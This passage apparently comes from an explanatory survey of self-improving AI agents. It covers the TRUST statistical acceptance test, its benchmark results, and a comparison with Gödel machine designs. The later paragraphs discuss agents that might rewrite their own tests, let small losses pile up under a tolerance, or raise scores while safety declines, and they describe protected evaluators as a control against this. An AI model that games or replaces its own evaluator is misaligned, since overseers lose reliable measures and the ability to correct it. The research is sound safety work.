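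Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that trying to avoid even one false acceptance can block too many useful changes. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. It starts each test with an evidence score of 1, raises the score when the new version does well enough against the current one, and lowers it otherwise. At an error level of 5%, it accepts the change if the score reaches 20.

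Gao and colleagues tested agents that could edit their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows, using two language models and three benchmarks. When the agents accepted any change that raised their test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, compared with 2.78% with TRUST. The largest drop from an earlier peak in performance averaged 4.96 percentage points without TRUST and 0.05 points with it.

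TRUST's guarantee is weaker than that of Wu and colleagues. It allows some bad changes, and it doesn't count losses below a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance were 1 percentage point, ten changes that each lowered performance by 0.9 points could lower it by 9 points in total without breaking the guarantee. Many small actions passed Yudkowsky's check in the same way. Wu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a similar gradual decline across updates to medical prediction models and called it "bio-creep".

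TRUST also reuses test tasks, so later versions may become good at those tasks without improving in general. It corrects for this by requiring more evidence as it reuses more tasks. But its guarantee holds only if the designer has chosen a large enough correction.

| System | When it accepts a change | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | It proves that switching is better than continuing | Every rewrite is an improvement, if the axioms are true |
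| Darwin Gödel Machine | The new agent runs and can still edit code | No guarantee that any change is an improvement |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A test provides strong evidence of a gain | A limited chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement |
| TRUST | A test provides strong evidence against an unacceptable loss | A limited expected share of unacceptable changes |

Neither statistical guarantee holds if the agent can rewrite the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of past attempts in a layer that the agent can't change. A new evaluator needs its own justification, because evidence gathered under the old one doesn't show that the new one is sound. Hyperagents can rewrite much more of their code, but in the main experiments they could not change how the researchers evaluated them or how the system selected parents. Only a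 Gödel machine may replace its own evaluator, and it must first prove that the replacement is beneficial.

A protected evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety or another property that people want, repeated self-modification could make the agent worse in that respect while its score rises. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour. They suggest that future systems include a part the agent can't modify, which can evaluate and stop the rest.
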